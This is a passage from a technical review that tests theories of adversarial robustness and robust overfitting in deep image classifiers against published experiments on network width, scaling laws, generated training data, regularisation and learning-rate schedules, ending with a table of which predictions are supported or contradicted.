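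A network trained without attacks can therefore be robust if its kernel comes from adversarial training. This changes Fu and Wang's prediction, because with a learned kernel, a long training run could approach a fairly robust network instead of an ordinary fragile one. That would fit the experiments better. But the frozen-kernel model was more robust than the adversarially trained network, so the attack's fading effect would not by itself explain a decline in robustness.

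Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, used the standard 200-epoch schedule and found that the kernel barely changed from one epoch to the next between epochs 10 and 100. Robust overfitting usually begins just after that, when the learning rate drops. A fixed-kernel explanation would work only if the kernel also stayed nearly constant through the drop.

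Hou and colleagues leave networks whose kernel changes during training to future work. The patch models in Li and Li and in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* let a network learn its features, but they cover only small networks and artificial data.

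## Which predictions hold in deep-network experiments?

The researchers who proposed the theories also ran most of the experiments described alongside them. Other groups have trained hundreds of robust networks, usually to raise accuracy rather than to check a theorem, but their results still test several predictions about network size, data, learning rates and smoothness.

### Larger networks

The expressivity argument for larger networks is that a robust classifier may need more parameters than an ordinary one. However, Hassani and Javanmard's random-features result shows that robust risk can rise beyond a certain width.

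Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with width factors up to 20, the largest their hardware could run. The lowest robust test error during training kept falling as the networks widened. The final error, measured at the end of training, rose over a range of narrow networks and fell again from a width factor of about 5. Increasing the factor from 10 to 20 reduced the lowest error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

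The random-features warning therefore does not apply to these networks, although width factors above 20 could still be harmful. Expressivity theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, improved the best error by only 1.4 points. Networks of every width overfitted, and at factor 20 the error still rose by 7 points late in training.

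Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size and data together. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and with few exceptions showed each image only once. To the resulting test losses under attack they fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Mᵇ + E,

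where N is the number of parameters, M the number of images, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. When the images were of high quality, the best N and the best M for a given computing budget both grew roughly as the square root of the budget.

A network can be too large for a fixed compute budget because it then trains on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters and the same training compute. This disadvantage of size comes from the compute budget, not from the random-features mechanism.

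In the fitted formula, robustness improves gradually, with no threshold size below which it is impossible, but further gains soon require much more computation. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. For 10²⁵ operations and perfect generated images, one version of their formula predicts a loss of 0.53, including an irreducible part E of 0.48. Robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

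The attack itself seems to cause much of that limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model misclassified. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them, some of which clearly showed an object of another class. The study is small, but it qualifies an assumption of the expressivity theories. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart in pixel values for a perfectly robust classifier to exist, but people would disagree with that classifier on about 7% of the attacked test images.

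These experiments do not test Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, which concerns networks that fit noise in their training data. With 100 million images, nd (the number of images times the input dimension) is about 300 billion, roughly a thousand times the number of parameters in the largest network in the scaling study, and training used most images only once.

Evidence from language models also favours larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports adversarial training of spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The target was to reduce the success rate of a strong text attack to 10%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach it, but each round of training took more compute. When the training attack only inserted random tokens, no model reached the target.

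*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers attack success by about 13 points. But that figure is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about worst-case attacks.

### Penalties and augmentation

In the linear regression model of Donhauser and colleagues, a ridge penalty and early stopping both make an overfitted model more robust. Rice and colleagues tried several remedies, each at its best setting, on an 18-layer residual network. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives robust test error in per cent.

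| Method | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 (ridge) penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

The paper gives two different final errors for the ridge penalty, but both are well above the error from early stopping. Strong penalties removed the late rise by preventing the network from fitting its training images, which left it with a worse final error. The linear theory is therefore right about early stopping, but a penalty is a poor substitute for early stopping in a deep network. The usual training recipe already includes a small ridge penalty, so the experiment does not show what happens without one.

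The extra images came from a large web collection, and an ordinary classifier labeled them. Robust test error then fluctuated by several points from epoch to epoch, which accounts for most of the difference between 40.2% and 47.1%. Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting in this run.

### More training images

Gaussian models predict that robust accuracy improves with more data. The approximate-smoothness bound of Xiao and colleagues contains an attack term that more data cannot reduce. Generated images allow large-scale tests of both.

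In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) added images from a publicly available diffusion model to the training data. The model turns random noise into images and was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images. The table shows robust test accuracy in per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
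|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | not reported | 58.50 |
| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| Wide ResNet, 267 million parameters | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

The smallest network, trained with 100 million generated images, beat the largest network trained without generated images. The runs with 100 million images also lasted five times as long as those with one million, so the last column does not isolate the effect of data.

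These generated images help even though the generator was trained on only the original 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that they fill gaps between the training images. In a feature space, 90% of the images altered by mixup had an original training image as their nearest neighbour, compared with 29% of the diffusion model's images. Another 29% of the diffusion model's images were closest to a test image. Even blurry samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

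Generated images are not independent draws from the true distribution, so these experiments support the direction of the Gaussian prediction but cannot test its √d rate. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where five million generated images added 0.9 points for a 152-layer network and 0.2 for a 50-layer one.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured the late decline directly. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, counting 50,000 images as one epoch, and varied only the number of generated images available. In runs with generated images, 30% of each batch came from the original training set. The table shows robust test accuracy, as a percentage, under a 40-step PGD attack.

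| Generated images | Best epoch | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 | 9.19 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 6.94 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 4.90 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 1.37 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 | 0.17 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 | 0.12 |

All these runs took the same number of steps with the same step sizes, so the attack term, LηΣαₜ, is the same in every row unless the constants change. Yet the decline almost disappears. The results don't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can be large while the actual gap is small. But they are strong evidence against the claim by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that this term causes robust overfitting.

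With 20 million generated images, longer training also raised final robust accuracy, from 64.8% after 400 epochs to 68.4% after 2,400, and early stopping brought no benefit. Each original image appeared about 480 times in the longest run. Seeing an image hundreds of times is therefore harmless if training includes enough other images.

The table also shows diminishing returns from adding images. At 400 epochs, increasing the number from one million to 50 million added only 0.7 points, and further progress required longer training or a larger network. Image quality also mattered. When the diffusion model used 5 sampling steps instead of 20, its images were clearly further from the real distribution by the usual measure, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

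Clean accuracy also fell during the run without generated images, from 84.6% to 82.6%. This drop was much smaller than the 9-point drop in robust accuracy, as Li and Li's memorisation theory would suggest.

More data and larger networks together produced most of the recent records. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy at best, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% a year later. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The 98 models listed for this attack all date from 2018 to 2024.

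The leading entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies an adversarially trained network to block small variations of its internal features around their means. None of the three families of theory predicts the gain from this method. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that diffusion models can also help when the classifier is trained to match their internal representations as well as to classify the images they generate.

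### When the decline begins

Stability bounds grow with the sum of the step sizes, so they grow more slowly once the learning rate drops. On CIFAR-10, however, robust test accuracy usually starts to decline at that point.

Rice and colleagues tested whether the abruptness of the learning-rate drop caused robust overfitting. One schedule lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs. Others lowered it linearly or along a cosine curve, or raised it and then lowered it. Robust overfitting appeared under all of them, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with a sudden drop.

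They also varied the learning rate used after the drop. The best robust error was 49.3% with a new rate of 0.05, 46.7% with 0.01 and 46.0% with 0.006, so smaller rates gave a larger brief improvement before overfitting set in. This fits the idea that large steps keep the parameters jumping around a good solution, while smaller ones let the network first settle and then fit the details of its training images. The usual stability bounds contain no mechanism for this later fitting.

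Robust overfitting does not always require a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN with an ℓ2 attack, robust test error began to rise after the ninth epoch, while the learning rate was still at its initial value of 0.01. On ImageNet, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks changed little until the learning rate fell to 0.001, then deteriorated. Another ImageNet network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, deteriorated gradually without any further drop.

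When Wang and colleagues trained without generated images, using batches of 2,048, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 86 of a 400-epoch run and at epoch 88 of an 800-epoch run. If the learning rate followed a cosine curve from 0.2 to zero, it was still about 0.18 and 0.19 at those peaks, so robust accuracy began to fall long before the learning rate became small.

By then the step sizes added up to about 400 in the shorter run and 430 in the longer one. This agrees with the stability theory of Xiao and colleagues, which predicts that the best stopping point comes at a fixed sum. But the run with batches of 512, which took four times as many steps per epoch, peaked after nearly the same number of epochs (91), when the sum was about 1,700. Three single runs cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that repeating the same images matters more than the sum of the step sizes.

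Fu and Wang's wide-network theory predicts that adversarial training eventually produces the same non-robust network as standard training. Doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered final robust accuracy only from 46.2% to 45.8%, which gives no sign of approaching that network. However, a learning rate that shrinks to zero would also slow any further decline.

### Smooth activations

The stability proofs assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, and replacing ReLU activations with a smooth function such as SiLU brings a network closer to meeting that assumption. The worst perturbation can still change abruptly as the weights change, so the approximate-smoothness theory still allows robust overfitting.

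Wang and colleagues trained networks with SiLU, a smooth activation function. Without generated images, these networks lost about 9 points of robust accuracy late in training, compared with 8.2 points for Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet. Robust overfitting therefore does not require kinks in the activation function.

The same runs also averaged the network's parameters during training, which should improve stability. But each older set of parameters got 0.995 times the weight of the next, so if the runs updated the average at every step, it covered roughly the last 200 steps. That is far fewer than in the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, which uses an average over the whole run.

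*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* attributes a reduction in overfitting to low-curvature activations. This would fit a theory in which the jump η depends on how quickly the parameter gradient changes with the input. Comparing Wang's and Rice's networks cannot test that theory, because their training losses, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules also differed.

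### Measuring gaps and stability

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks across seven datasets and ten architectures in *PRBench*. Some networks were trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training) and others on random ones. Adversarial training protected better against worst-case attacks, and in most cases against random perturbations too, but it led to larger generalization gaps and lower clean accuracy.

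Stability theory predicts this order of gaps because averaging a smooth loss over random perturbations leaves it smooth, whereas taking the maximum can create kinks. But random perturbations are much weaker than adversarial ones, so almost any theory in which the gap grows with attack strength would predict the same order.

Zhang and colleagues also adapt the bound of Xiao and colleagues to the standard classification loss. In their version, the gradient jump is 4L_zε + 2L, where L and L_z describe the network's output instead of its loss. The 2L term remains when ε is zero, so the adapted bound loses the main advantage of the original, which reduces to the bound for standard training in that case.

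The choice of norm provides another rough test. Xing and colleagues expected adversarial training to be less stable under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, the late rise in robust test error was larger under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 (8.2 against 2.7 percentage points), SVHN (6.6 against 1.2) and CIFAR-100 (6.7 against 5.7), but smaller on ImageNet (22.8 against 31.8). The radii do not represent equally strong attacks, so these figures cannot establish whether the prediction holds.

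All of this evidence is indirect, because stability concerns two runs whose training sets differ in one example. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) comes closer by recording the largest gradient norms during standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at several perturbation radii. These measurements estimate the constant L, which limits how far the differing example can push the two runs apart in one step. They do not show whether the shared examples push the runs further apart, the effect that distinguishes theories of adversarial training from the standard theory.

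A direct test of the stability bounds would be to train two networks with the same random choices on training sets that differ in one image, and record the distance between their parameters and between their losses. It would also need a control pair trained on identical data, because tiny rounding differences can grow as a deep network trains. Repeating the test with and without an attacker, and across a drop in the learning rate, would show whether the runs separate when the bounds predict.

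### Predictions and results

| Theory | Prediction | Result in deep networks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Larger networks are more robust | Best error falls up to width factor 20 | Supported |
| Expressivity | Robustness on images needs exponentially many parameters | Gains are gradual, and nobody has shown that images resemble the worst case | Untested |
| Random features | Robustness falls beyond some width | No such fall up to width factor 20 | Contradicted at these sizes |
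| Gaussian models | More data improves robust accuracy | Large gains on CIFAR-10, small ones on ImageNet | Supported |
| Gaussian models | The data needed grows as √d | Experiments vary the number of images, not d | Untested |
| Approximate smoothness | An attack term that data cannot reduce drives the decline | Decline nearly vanishes with 500,000 generated images | Contradicted |
| Stability bounds | Overfitting follows the sum of step sizes | Decline often starts when the sum slows, and batch size changes the sum at the peak | Contradicted |
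| Approximate smoothness | Overfitting can persist with smooth activations | SiLU networks lose about 9 points | Supported |
| Stability bounds | Worst-case training leaves larger gaps than random perturbations | Zhang and colleagues find this order | Supported, but not specific to stability |
| Stability bounds | An attacker makes runs that differ in one example separate faster | Only gradient lengths measured | Untested |
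| Linear regression | Early stopping improves robustness | It recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy | Supported |
| Linear regression | A ridge penalty works much like early stopping | Final error stays well above early stopping | Contradicted |
| Memorisation | Clean accuracy largely survives the decline | It rises or falls slightly in most CIFAR-10 runs | Supported, with exceptions |
| Fixed-kernel wide networks | Long adversarial training ends at the standard network | About 46% robust accuracy remains after 800 epochs | Contradicted over this length of training |
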